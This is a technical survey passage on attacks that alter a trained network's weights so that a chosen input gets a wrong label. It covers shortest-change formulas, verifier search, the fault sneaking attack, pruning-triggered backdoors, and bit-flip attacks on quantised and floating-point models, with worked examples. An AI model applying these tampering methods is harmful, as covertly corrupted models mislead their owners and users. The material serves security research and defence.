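In the last layer, the shifts on other inputs grow in proportion to the change. If the attacker continues in the same direction until the margin is −2 instead of 0, the spread change doubles in length and moves the two other inputs by 3.05 and 1.52. The chosen input gets its target label about halfway through, so the second half only adds to the unwanted shifts on other inputs. A method that works in steps should check the margin after each step and stop once the target leads by a small preset amount.

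The chosen label needs some lead, because a tie leaves the result to the software's tie-breaking rule, and rounding could change it. Evans and Tanner aim for a margin of −0.002 in their experiment, whereas training on cross-entropy has no such stopping point.

That experiment compares the formula with ordinary training in a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The network's nonlinear function is LeakyReLU, which is invertible because it shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. For one input, the formula gave the shortest change to each layer. Each layer was then trained alone towards the target label, with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the change. The table gives the length of each trained change, followed by the final margin. A negative margin means that the label changed.

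| Layer | Theoretical minimum | Trained, λ = 1 | Trained, λ = 100 | Trained, λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 (−1.75) | 0.043 (5.29) | 0.022 (5.48) |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 (−15.17) | 0.126 (1.53) | 0.074 (3.18) |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 (−4.25) | 0.130 (0.80) | 0.087 (2.42) |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 (−4.93) | 0.110 (−0.32) | 0.090 (0.76) |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 (−14.17) | 0.112 (−0.40) | 0.091 (0.73) |

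With a weak penalty, training changed the label in every layer but made a larger change than necessary. In layer 5 it ended at a margin of −14.17, with a change almost four times as long as needed. With λ = 100, training succeeded in layers 4 and 5, where the change was only 6 or 7% longer than the minimum, but failed in the other three. With λ = 200 it failed in every layer. No single penalty suited all the layers, but a rule based on the margin would stop training at the right point in each.

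None of the seven successful changes was shorter than the theoretical minimum. The last layer allows a more precise test because the margin is linear in that layer's weights. A straight line through the results for λ = 100 and λ = 200 reaches zero margin at a length of about 0.105, the predicted value.

Each hidden-layer figure is the smallest change that produces one particular set of new logits, in which only two of the four change. An attacker who only wants the label can let the other two change as well, so a smaller change to the weights may exist. The same straight-line estimate gives about 0.174 for layer 2, below the listed 0.198, but it is rough because the margin is not linear in that layer's weights.

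### The bound on a pruned ResNet-18

Evans and Tanner tested the lower bound on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They had planted a backdoor that is activated by pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero to save memory. For one input with a margin of 2.55, they estimated the Lipschitz constant at about 564. By that estimate, changing the label requires a parameter change of length at least 2.55/(√2 × 564), or about 0.0032.

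| Sparsity | √2 L‖δ‖ | Margin after pruning | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 | No |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 | No |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 | No |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 | No |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 | Yes |

At 10% sparsity, √2 L‖δ‖ is below the margin, so the bound rules out a label change. From 11% the bound permits one, but the label changed only at 17%, when √2 L‖δ‖ was about 29 times the margin. (The printed length of the change at 11% is probably a misprint, because it does not multiply out to 5.40 and is longer than the one at 12%.) Much of the gap probably arises because pruning selects weights by their size instead of following the margin's gradient, so most of the change's length has little effect on this input. A change chosen for this input could be much shorter and still change the label.

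The result at 10% is also not quite a guarantee, because the estimated constant describes how fast the logits can change near the original parameters. A deep network's logits contain products of weights from different layers, so this rate changes as the parameters move, and no single constant holds for all parameter values. A strict proof would need a constant that holds throughout the region the change could reach.

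### When the later layers cannot be inverted

Most networks in use do not meet the invertibility assumption, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the originals cannot be recovered. The formula still applies if every relevant unit is active before and after the change, because ReLU then leaves their values unchanged. Pooling, which replaces a patch of activations with their maximum or average, also loses information. Evans and Tanner suggest choosing any set of activations that would produce the right pooled value, such as a patch filled with that value. The resulting change works but may not be the smallest.

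For large models, a linear approximation based on the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each activation, replaces the inverse. If the aim is only to close the margin m, this approximation estimates the shortest parameter change as −mg/‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. The length of this change is m/‖g‖. In the last layer, ‖g‖ is √2‖z‖, so the estimate matches the exact formula. In earlier layers, it is reliable only while the change is small enough that few units switch on or off.

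They applied the approximation to Phi-2, a language model with 32 layers, and found the later layers more sensitive than the earlier ones. They also used it to predict how far they could compress the model by lowering the rank of its weight matrices, that is, rebuilding them from fewer independent directions. On the inputs they tried, the lowest safe rank was about 1,900 according to the approximation and about 2,100 according to the lower bound, which should be the more cautious of the two.

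An approximation that is accurate only for small changes can still be used to reach a distant target if it is recomputed along the way. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to repair text classifiers, with the correct label as the target. It changes the second-to-last layer in two transformer models, BERT and DistilBERT. Each round linearises the margins, finds the smallest change that meets all the requirements and applies it. The process stops once the correct label leads by at least 1.0 on every input under repair, which took four to six rounds for sets of 47 to 108 inputs.

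They also required each reference input's existing label to keep a lead of at least 0.3. On the sentiment task, 2 of 800 reference inputs ended slightly below this limit in one model and 14 of 800 in the other because the linear approximation was inexact, but all of them kept their labels. The size of the change also depended on the gradient, consistent with the rule m/‖g‖. BERT's margins were about one-ninth as sensitive to the layer's weights as DistilBERT's, and its repair needed a larger change even after some extra training to raise the sensitivity.

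### Exact search with a verifier

Approximations don't show whether a smaller change exists. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, find out with a verifier, a program that either finds an input with a given property or proves that there is none. Verifiers normally hold the weights fixed and search over inputs. Goldberger and colleagues instead fix the input and build a new network whose inputs are the changes to one layer's weights. The verifier then decides whether any change of size at most δ produces the required label. They try a smaller δ if one does and a larger δ if none does, halving the search range each time until they have the minimum to within a small tolerance.

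Their example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs. For the input (3, 4), the hidden activations are (0, 2) and the logits are −2 and 2. If only the last layer may change, the smallest change that makes the logits tie has an L-infinity norm of 1. The general formula gives the same result, since the margin divided by twice the sum of the features is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1.

The first layer is an example of why a tie is a poor target. Moving its weights by 2/7 (about 0.29) switches off the only active unit and makes both logits zero. The other label wins outright only if the inactive unit switches on, which requires a change of more than 5/7 (about 0.71). An exact search that accepts ties would therefore return 2/7, less than half the change the attacker needs.

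When only the last layer changes and the L-infinity norm measures the size of the change, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Goldberger and colleagues used a handwritten-digit network with 150 hidden units and 1,500 last-layer weights. Its owner had trained it to give preset labels to 100 unusual images, as a watermark to prove ownership. The researchers took each image separately and found the smallest change that would give it any label other than its preset one.

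| Measure | Average smallest size | Range | Weights changed, in the case shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 27.95 | 21.56 to 35.91 | 1 |
| L-infinity | 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.38 | Nearly all |

The trade-off is the same as in the worked example. Clean accuracy, originally 97%, averaged 94% after the L1 changes but fell to 56% in the worst case, while after the L-infinity changes it stayed between 86% and 88%. The L-infinity measure also does not penalize needless changes to the eight uninvolved classes, which may explain part of its lower average. In every case the new label was the runner-up, so an attacker who insists on a particular label will often need a larger change than those tested here.

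### Changing several layers at once

Allowing changes in more layers never increases the length of the shortest change needed, because the attacker can leave the extra layers alone. Evans and Tanner prove this but find no closed-form formula for the multi-layer case. In a ten-layer network without nonlinear functions, the changes they found by training became shorter as they allowed more layers to change.

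*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends the verifier method to several layers. The extended method cuts the network into parts, proposes new activations at each cut and finds the smallest one-layer change for each part. In a small constructed example, the best one-layer change has an L1 size of 2.21, while changing two layers requires only 2.11. A change of 0.01 in an early weight removes an activation that later weights would have greatly enlarged, and a change of 2.1 in the last layer makes the rest of the correction.

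The gain was much smaller on a trained network. For 2,000 handwritten digits that each needed a new label, the average L-infinity size of the change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one. The one-layer search usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and was limited to 1,000 seconds. The two-layer search tries activations only at grid points, so it cannot guarantee finding the minimum. A single trial with three layers returned a change of 0.25, larger than any of the one-layer results. Extra layers cannot raise the true minimum, so the search probably missed a smaller change.

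The problem is difficult because changes in different layers multiply one another's effects, so the equations contain products of unknowns. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that deciding whether a permitted parameter change can produce given outputs is then as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds for a single fixed input, for very small permitted changes, and even for networks with no nonlinear functions, where the usual questions about inputs are easy.

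Many exact verifiers use mixed-integer linear programs, which never multiply unknowns together. According to Wurm, the multi-parameter problem cannot be written as such a program of reasonable size unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe are different are the same. The theorem concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be manageable. Its proof also uses parameters that appear in two places, as weights in convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when each parameter appears only once, or when only one parameter may change.

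## Keeping the change to a few parameters

Evans and Tanner's formula for the shortest change to a last layer changes every source and target weight that multiplies a nonzero feature. An attacker who has to rewrite parameters one at a time would rather change fewer of them, even if the overall change is longer, but the smallest sufficient set is hard to find. A last layer with 200 features and ten classes has 2,010 parameters, which form about 2 million pairs and 3 × 10²⁶ sets of ten. A linear program can decide whether changing a given set is enough, but there are too many sets to check them all. Gradients do not solve the problem either, because the number of changed parameters (the L0 size) takes only whole-number values and has no useful slope.

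Two early methods get around this. The gradient descent attack (GDA) first changes many parameters, then undoes as many of those changes as possible. The fault sneaking attack of Zhao and colleagues includes the number of changed parameters in the quantity it minimises.

### Follow the gradient, then prune

GDA begins like training on a single mislabelled image. Repeated gradient steps move the network's output for the chosen input towards the target label, making small changes to many parameters. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) lists two techniques that make the result smaller and less noticeable: searching layer by layer for the place to make the change, and compressing the change. Zhao and colleagues describe the compression as a loop. The attacker resets the smallest remaining change to zero, checks that the chosen input still gets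 the target label, and repeats this until another deletion would lose the label.

Later descriptions of GDA do not fully agree. *SNIFF* likens it to the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount. If GDA changed parameters this way, the changes would all be the same size, and there would be no smallest one to delete. Khalid and colleagues describe ordinary gradient descent finding the changes, which fits better with a compression step that deletes the smallest ones. They say that the deletions protect other inputs, whereas *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* says that the gradient steps alter too many parameters. Both reasons can hold. In a last layer with ReLU features, no entry of the change moves any input away from the target, so deleting an entry never moves another input's logits further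 from their old values.

The descriptions also differ on how many images GDA can handle. Bai and colleagues group it with methods designed to mislabel several images, but Zhao and colleagues say it can mislabel only one. Khalid and colleagues also describe it as targeting a single specified input.

Even with compression, GDA has to alter hundreds of parameters in a typical ResNet for CIFAR-10, and the number depends strongly on the layer, according to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*.

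### How much pruning can remove

A change that only just produces the chosen label fails if any part of it is removed, so the gradient steps have to overshoot before pruning can work. In the earlier example, with features (4, 2, 1, 0) and a margin of 2, the steps move three target weights up and three source weights down, each in proportion to its feature. The table shows how many of these six changes remain after pruning, depending on where the steps stop.

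| Margin when the steps stop | Weights changed after pruning | L2 size after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 6 | 0.31 |
| −0.20 | 4 | 0.33 |
| −0.70 | 2 | 0.36 |
| −3.40 | 1 | 0.51 |

Stopping just past zero keeps the change short, but reducing it to one weight requires gradient steps that go more than two and a half times as far as needed to cross zero. The deletions then use up almost all of the excess, leaving a final margin of about −0.06 in the last row.

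In this example, pruning deletes the weights in the right order because the weight on the largest feature is the best one to keep. The order is always right when the attacker changes only last-layer weights for one chosen input and no other label matters. It can be wrong if the attacker must also preserve the label of a reference input.

Suppose the attacker may change only the target label's weights on two features. The chosen input has features (3, 2) and a margin of 2, and a reference input with the same source label has features (3, 0) and a margin of 1.5. Gradient steps on the chosen input raise the two weights by 0.48 and 0.32. This lowers the chosen input's margin by 2.08, which changes its label, and lowers the reference input's margin by 1.44, so the reference input keeps its label. Pruning tests whether the smaller change can be removed, but the chosen input's margin would then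 fall by only 1.44, so both changes stay. Raising the second weight alone by 1.01 would have changed the chosen input's label without affecting the reference input's margin.

Pruning misses this solution because it only deletes changes and never enlarges the ones it keeps. Increasing the surviving weight after the deletion would not help here, because the first weight would have to rise by 0.67 to change the chosen input's label, and that would also change the reference input's label.

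Deeper in the network, the initial gradient can also miss a sparse solution. In the two-unit example, unit B was inactive, so its bias had a gradient of zero, even though raising that bias by 1.5 was enough to produce the target label. If gradient steps change only that layer's biases, B's bias stays the same until something else activates B, and pruning cannot select that bias if it never changes.

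### The objective of the fault sneaking attack

Zhao and colleagues avoid the separate pruning stage. They take R images, of which the first S must change label, and minimise

D(δ) + Σᵢ cᵢ · max( maxⱼ≠ᵣ₍ᵢ₎ Zⱼ(xᵢ) − Zᵣ₍ᵢ₎(xᵢ), 0 ).

Here D(δ) is the L0 or L2 norm of the change δ, Zⱼ(xᵢ) is the altered network's logit for class j on image i, and r(i) is the label that image i must have. r(i) is the target label for the first S images and the existing label for the rest.

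Each image's term is called a hinge. If the required label's logit is 2 below the highest other logit, the hinge is 2. The hinge is zero whenever the required label's logit equals or exceeds the highest other logit, no matter by how much. An image that already has the right label therefore contributes nothing to the gradient used to change the parameters.

The numbers cᵢ set the penalty for a wrong label relative to the penalty for changing parameters. Under the L0 size, each changed parameter adds 1 to the objective. If the chosen label trails by 2 on the chosen input and c is 0.4, leaving the label wrong adds only 0.8, so the best solution is to change nothing. In this example, c must be above 0.5 before changing one parameter can improve the objective.

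### Splitting the problem in two

The hinge terms have gradients almost everywhere, but the count does not. Zhao and colleagues separate them with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a technique from the 1970s that splits a problem into easier parts and then makes the solutions agree. They introduce a second copy of the change, z, and require z = δ. The copy z carries the size penalty, while δ carries the labels. A third list of numbers, s, keeps a running total of the difference between them. Each round consists of three updates:

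1. Choose z to minimise D(z) + (ρ/2)‖z − δ + s‖².
2. Choose δ to minimise the sum of the hinges plus (ρ/2)‖z − δ + s‖².
3. Replace s with s + z − δ.

The number ρ controls how strongly the two copies pull on each other. The update for z has an exact solution, which depends on the choice of D. The update for δ does not, because it contains the whole network. Zhao and colleagues replace each hinge with its linear approximation and add a penalty on moving far from the current δ, which gives

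δ ← [ ρ(z + s) + αRδ − Σ∇gᵢ ] / (αR + ρ),

where ∇gᵢ is the parameter gradient of image i's hinge term and a larger α makes the steps smaller. The new δ is a weighted average of z + s and the old δ, minus a gradient step. One round costs about as much as a training step on the R images. By Zhao and colleagues' account, ADMM usually settles within a few tens of rounds.

### Thresholding and shrinking

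With the L0 penalty, the update for z can treat each parameter separately. Let v be one entry of δ − s. Setting the matching entry of z to v costs 1, because the parameter counts as changed, and setting it to zero costs ρv²/2. The better choice is therefore

z = v if v² > 2/ρ, and z = 0 otherwise.

This rule, known as hard thresholding, leaves large changes as they are and sets small ones to zero. The rule for the L2 penalty instead multiplies the whole list v by one factor, 1 − 1/(ρ‖v‖), or sets everything to zero if ‖v‖ is below 1/ρ.

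Suppose that ρ is 32 and v is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1). The L0 threshold is √(2/32) = 0.25, so the L0 rule gives (0.5, 0.3, 0). The L2 factor is about 0.947, so the L2 rule gives (0.474, 0.284, 0.095). This makes the change about 5% shorter but does not set any entry to zero. Under the L2 rule, the change to a parameter stays at zero only if no gradient ever moved that parameter or if the rule sets the whole change to zero.

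The running total s lets a discarded change return, which GDA's pruning does not allow. If z holds a parameter's change at zero while fitting the labels keeps moving δ in one direction, s grows in the opposite direction. The difference δ − s then grows in magnitude until it crosses the threshold, and the change in z becomes nonzero again.

### Parameter counts on handwritten digits

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two small networks with the same design, which ended in three fully connected layers. One reached 99.5% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The other reached only 79.5% on CIFAR-10. Two years later, Bai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 that reached 92.16% on the same dataset. The counts from Zhao and colleagues are early results on small networks, so they do not show how many parameters an attacker would need to change in a large modern one.

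The MNIST attacks changed parameters in one fully connected layer at a time, under the L0 penalty. Every image in the set had to change label, so there were no reference inputs.

| Layer attacked | Parameters in layer | Changed for 1 image | Changed for 4 images | Changed for 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
| Second | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
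| Last | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

The attack needed to change far fewer parameters in the last layer than in any other, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to that layer's more direct influence on the output. The layer's small size must also be a reason, since for one image the attack changed 11% of the last layer's parameters but only 7% of the first layer's.

They then allowed changes only to the weights or only to the biases of the last layer.

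| Images to change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed, weights only | 236 | 458 | 715 | 1,644 |
| Biases changed, biases only | 2 | 4 | Failed | Failed |

Changing only the biases failed at four images because it shifts the logits of every image by the same amount. Changing the weights succeeded every time, but for eight images the attack altered 82% of the weights.

The result for two biases also shows a weakness in the search. The last layer's 2,010 parameters include its ten biases, so the search that ended with 222 changes could have found the two-bias change instead. The single bias attack changes only one bias.

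The second bias probably changes because the source and target biases have gradients of 1 and −1. If the search starts from zero and the source remains the strongest competitor, the two biases always move by equal amounts, so the threshold keeps both or removes both. The same argument applies to the two weights on each feature, which fits the even counts of 222 and 236.

### Fewer parameters or a shorter change

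Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack on the last layer with each penalty in turn, this time with reference inputs in all three settings.

| Images to change | Images to keep | L0 penalty: parameters changed | L0 penalty: length | L2 penalty: parameters changed | L2 penalty: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,026 | 863 | 1,431 | 393 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,208 | 804 | 1,432 | 344 |
| 5 | 15 | 1,606 | 498 | 1,964 | 226 |

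For one image, the L0 penalty reduced the number of changed parameters by 28% but more than doubled the length of the change. The other two settings show the same trade-off. The L2 version changed 1,431 parameters in one ten-image setting and 1,432 in the other, which suggests that it altered nearly every parameter with a nonzero gradient, as expected from the shrinking rule.

These lengths are surprisingly large. A length of 863 spread over 1,026 parameters means a typical change of about 27 per parameter, and the L2 version's is about 10, while weights in a trained last layer are usually well below 1. The figures may be squared lengths or use a different scale, so the ranking of the lengths is more reliable than their exact ratio.

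### How far the results are from the sparsest change

For the last layer, a standard result about linear programs puts an upper limit on how many parameters need to change. The logits are linear in that layer's parameters, so requiring one class to beat the nine others gives nine linear inequalities per image. If any change to the parameters satisfies m linear inequalities, some change to at most m parameters also satisfies them.

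| Images to change | Images to keep | Changes certain to be enough | Changes made under the L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 222 |
| 4 | 0 | 36 | 682 |
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 15 | 180 | 1,606 |

In each case the attack changed at least eight times as many parameters as necessary. The sparser changes might need larger individual values, but Zhao and colleagues allow any value the number format can hold.

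The counts sometimes fell as the task became harder, which also suggests that the search was incomplete. When one, two or four MNIST images had to change label, the attack tended to alter fewer parameters as R rose from 200 to 1,000. Zhao and colleagues explain that preserving more labels keeps the altered network closer to the original. However, if the 1,000 images include the 200, any change that works for the 1,000 also works for the 200. In that case, the true minimum for 200 images cannot be higher than for 1,000, and the search with 200 images must have missed a sparser change.

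This can happen because the thresholding rule leaves any change above the threshold as it is. Once every image has its required label with some room to spare, all the hinge gradients are zero. If also z = δ, s = 0 and every nonzero change is above the threshold, none of the three updates alters anything, however many parameters have been changed. In the earlier example with a reference input, the method would stay at the two changes of 0.48 and 0.32 when ρ is 50, because both are above the threshold of 0.2. The one-parameter solution is better, but none of the updates would move the method towards it.

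The theory behind the method does not guarantee that it changes as few parameters as possible. Zhao and colleagues base their update for δ partly on *Linearized ADMM for Non-convex Non-smooth Optimization with Convergence Analysis*, in which Liu, Shen and Gu (2017) prove that any limit their algorithm approaches is a KKT point. Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. For the L0 penalty, these conditions are so weak that any change that gives all the required labels with room to spare meets them, whether it alters one parameter or all 2,010.

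Even this guarantee does not clearly cover the fault sneaking attack. Liu, Shen and Gu assume that the part of the objective assigned to δ has a smoothly varying gradient, but the hinge has a kink where two logits are equal. They also assume that the objective grows without limit as the change grows, but the L0 count never exceeds the number of parameters. Limiting the parameters to a bounded range would remove this second problem.

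ADMM can fail to converge on problems of this general kind. *A two-level distributed algorithm for nonconvex constrained optimization* (2019) notes that researchers have seen it diverge when they applied it directly to nonconvex problems. Bai and colleagues, who use a different form of ADMM, say they cannot guarantee convergence because they solve one of the updates only approximately, by gradient descent, but they report that it converged well in practice.

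Pruning can produce a smaller change than a more systematic objective. When Bai and colleagues adapted GDA and the fault sneaking attack to networks with compressed weights, GDA flipped fewer bits in all eight comparisons. It was also faster, taking 0.67 seconds per image against 2.71 on CIFAR-10, and 62 seconds against 65 on ImageNet. However, GDA had the advantage of using no reference inputs, while the fault sneaking attack had to preserve the labels of 128 or 512 images. The fault sneaking attack probably needed some of its extra flips to preserve those labels, and it may have made the rest because its search tends to settle on changes that are far from the sparsest.

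## Steps limited by how parameters are stored

GDA and the fault sneaking attack both let a parameter change by any amount. But a computer stores each parameter as a fixed number of bits, and an attacker who flips one bit can reach only the few values that differ from the old one by that single bit. The size of the change depends on which bit flips and on the number format.

### What one flip does to an 8-bit weight

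Engineers often quantise a network before putting it to use, which means rounding its weights to a small set of evenly spaced values to save memory and time. In the scheme of *Bit Flip Attack*, each layer has one step size Δ, equal to the layer's largest weight divided by 127. Each weight is Δ times a whole number, which takes up eight bits in a code called two's complement:

w = Δ · (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀)

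Each b is 0 or 1. The top bit, b₇, counts negatively, so it determines the sign. The whole number can lie anywhere from −128 to 127, but a single flip reaches only eight of the 255 other values. For the number 85, whose digits are 01010101, these are the eight:

| | b₇ | b₆ | b₅ | b₄ | b₃ | b₂ | b₁ | b₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit now | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change if flipped | −128 | −64 | +32 | −16 | +8 | −4 | +2 | −1 |
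| New number | −43 | 21 | 117 | 69 | 93 | 81 | 87 | 84 |

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* uses the first of these flips, from 85 to −43, as its illustration. The flip occurs in the output layer and makes the network give a wrong output.

Each bit can move the weight in only one direction, because a 0 can only become a 1 and a 1 can only become a 0. The largest move is 128Δ, slightly more than the layer's largest weight. Using fewer bits per weight does not make this move smaller. With four bits, Δ is the largest weight divided by 7, and flipping the top bit moves the weight by 8Δ, again slightly more than the largest weight.

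The earlier chosen input has features (4, 2, 1, 0), and its target label is the runner-up, trailing by a margin of 2. Suppose that Δ is 0.005 and that the target's weight on the first feature is stored as 20, or 00010100 in binary. To produce the target label by changing only this weight, the attacker must raise the stored number by more than 100. The two largest upward flips add 64 and 32, for a total of 96, so the attacker needs a third flip, which adds 8. Together, the three flips raise the weight by 0.52 and reduce the margin to −0.08.

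If the source's weight on the same feature is stored as 85, one flip is enough, because flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 0.64 and the margin by 2.56. Both attacks change one parameter, but the single-flip attack makes the larger change. The attack with the fewest flips may therefore not be the one with the smallest parameter change, so an attacker who wants to minimize flips has to search for bits directly.

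### Floating point and its exponent

Unquantised networks usually store parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold the mantissa, the digits that the exponent scales. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping a mantissa bit changes a number by at most half the number's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.15625 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10³⁷.

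Flipping any of the other exponent bits has a much smaller effect. The exponent of 0.15625 is stored as 01111100. Flipping one of the last two digits doubles or quadruples the number, and flipping any of the five 1s divides it by at least 16. An attacker who flips one exponent bit can therefore increase this weight only by a factor of 2, 4 or 2¹²⁸.

Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image networks. In most of them, 40 to 50% of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip removed more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. In the five networks where they compared flips from 0 to 1 with flips from 1 to 0, every such flip was from 0 to 1. This makes sense because changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can only shrink a parameter, and trained parameters are already small.

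They also tried the one-input problem, with one chosen image per class. They counted the single flips that gave the image a particular wrong label while reducing the network's accuracy by less than 5%. In a digit network with 21,840 parameters, 141 different flips turned the chosen 4 into a 6, and 209 turned the chosen 6 into a 0. In an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, the counts for three pairs of classes ranged from about 3,000 to 8,000. One flip can therefore be enough when parameters are stored in floating point. Some of these flips are probably in weights whose features are zero for most inputs, since even an enormous weight has no effect when it multiplies zero.

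These results gave quantisation a reputation for protecting networks. In *Bit Flip Attack*, one random flip of the highest exponent bit made a floating-point ResNet-18 useless, while 100 random flips in an 8-bit version lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same contrast in newer networks, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a 16-bit floating-point format, one exponent flip moved a model's output by 38% of its scale, and ten or more random flips produced values that were no longer numbers. In 8-bit integers, 300 random flips left the output within about 0.004 of the original. An attacker therefore has to choose carefully which bits to flip in a quantised network, and the methods below were all built or adapted for such networks.

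### From a parameter's gradient to a score for each bit

The formula for w makes the choice easy to begin. If g is the gradient of the margin for a weight, the chain rule gives the gradient for each of its bits:

∂m/∂bᵢ = g · Δ · 2ⁱ for i = 0 to 6, and ∂m/∂b₇ = −128 · g · Δ.

One backward pass gives g for every weight, and multiplying g by fixed constants gives the gradient for every bit. The attacker also has to check each bit's current value, because flipping a 0 to 1 changes the margin by about the bit's gradient, while flipping a 1 to 0 has about the opposite effect. For the source weight stored as 85, g is 4 and Δ is 0.005. The top bit is 0 and has a gradient of −2.56, so flipping it lowers the margin by 2.56. The next bit is 1 and has a gradient of 1.28, so flipping it lowers the margin by 1.28. The third bit is 0 and has a gradient of 0.64, so flipping it would raise the margin.

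In the last layer these predictions are exact and the effects of several flips add up, because the margin is linear in the weights and each weight is linear in its bits. Suppose the target is the runner-up, only the last-layer weights of the source and target classes may change, and the labels of other inputs don't matter. The attacker can then find the smallest number of flips by ranking the bits by how much flipping each one lowers the margin, then flipping them in order from the largest reduction down until the label changes. The problem becomes hard when other inputs must keep their labels, or when the flips are in earlier layers, where flipping a top bit is a large step and the gradient may predict its effect badly.

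### Progressive bit search

Because gradients can be misleading, the progressive bit search in *Bit Flip Attack* uses them only to shortlist one bit per layer. It then keeps the flip that raises the actual loss most and repeats the search. Rakin, He and Fan designed it to ruin a network's overall accuracy, so it measures the loss on a batch of ordinary images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. The attacker can use the network's original predictions instead of the correct labels.

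A ResNet-18 has about 20 layers with weights, so each round needs about 20 trial flips, while testing every bit would take 93 million. The search is greedy, so it takes the best single flip available in each round and doesn't consider combinations. It can flip a bit back in a later round, but this rarely happened.

Thirteen flips reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Quantising the network had already lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points. A ResNet-50 needed 11 flips and an AlexNet 17. Each figure is the median of five trials. On CIFAR-10, networks with four, six and eight bits per weight needed similar numbers of flips, as one would expect if flipping the top bit changes a weight by about the same amount in each format.

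The last layer is a better target for changing one answer while preserving the others, because each of its weights affects only one logit. Errors introduced in early layers grow as they pass through later ones and reach every class, so early layers are better targets for reducing overall accuracy. In a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 20 bit flips confined to the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 confined to the last layer left it at 85%.

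### Moving a whole class

*T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) replaces the loss with cross-entropy towards a label of the attacker's choice and searches for bit flips that lower it. The search considers only bits that can flip in the direction that lowers the loss. The attack can have one of three goals: to give every input the target label, to give it to all inputs of one source class, or to give it to that class while inputs of other classes keep their labels. For the last goal, one part of the loss pulls images of the source class towards the target label, and the other holds images of other classes to their correct labels.

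On ImageNet, the goal was to make networks label hens as geese. The search used 25 photographs of hens, and success was measured on 25 others.

| Goal | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input becomes "goose" | 32.6 | 21.0 | 17.3 |
| All hens become "goose" | 16.7 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| All hens become "goose", others keep their labels | 27.3 | 40.3 | 45.3 |

These numbers of flips are averages over three trials, and every attack succeeded on at least 98% of the images it was meant to change. Protecting the other classes required up to four times as many flips and only partly worked, since the networks lost between about 10 and 38 percentage points of accuracy.

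T-BFA can target a single image, but it is not designed to. Bit flips that relabel a whole class act on features its images share, so an unusual image may keep its label while the labels of typical images change.

### Choosing all the flips at once

The 2021 method by Bai and colleagues is designed for a single chosen input and selects all the bit flips together. Limiting the changes to the last-layer weights of the source and target classes leaves 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192 bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, but there are still about 5 × 10²³ ways to choose seven of them.

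Each bit is a variable that must be 0 or 1. If b is the list of current bits and b̂ the list after the attack, the problem is to minimise

L₁(b̂) + λL₂(b̂), where every entry of b̂ is 0 or 1 and ‖b̂ − b‖² ≤ k.

L₁ is zero once the network gives the chosen input its target label by a set margin, and L₂ is the cross-entropy on the reference inputs with their correct labels. λ sets how much the reference inputs count. Each flipped bit adds 1 to the squared distance between the lists, so the last condition limits the attack to k flips. This is a binary integer programme. Large ones are hard to solve because there is no gradient to follow between 0 and 1.

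Bai and colleagues therefore let the bits take fractional values temporarily, using a geometric fact from earlier work on integer programming. For n bits, the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. These corners all lie on a sphere of radius √n/2 around the cube's centre, and every other point of the cube lies inside that sphere. With two bits, the cube is a square and the sphere is the circle through its four corners. Requiring a point to be both in the cube and on the sphere is therefore equivalent to requiring every bit to be 0 or 1, but uses only continuous conditions.

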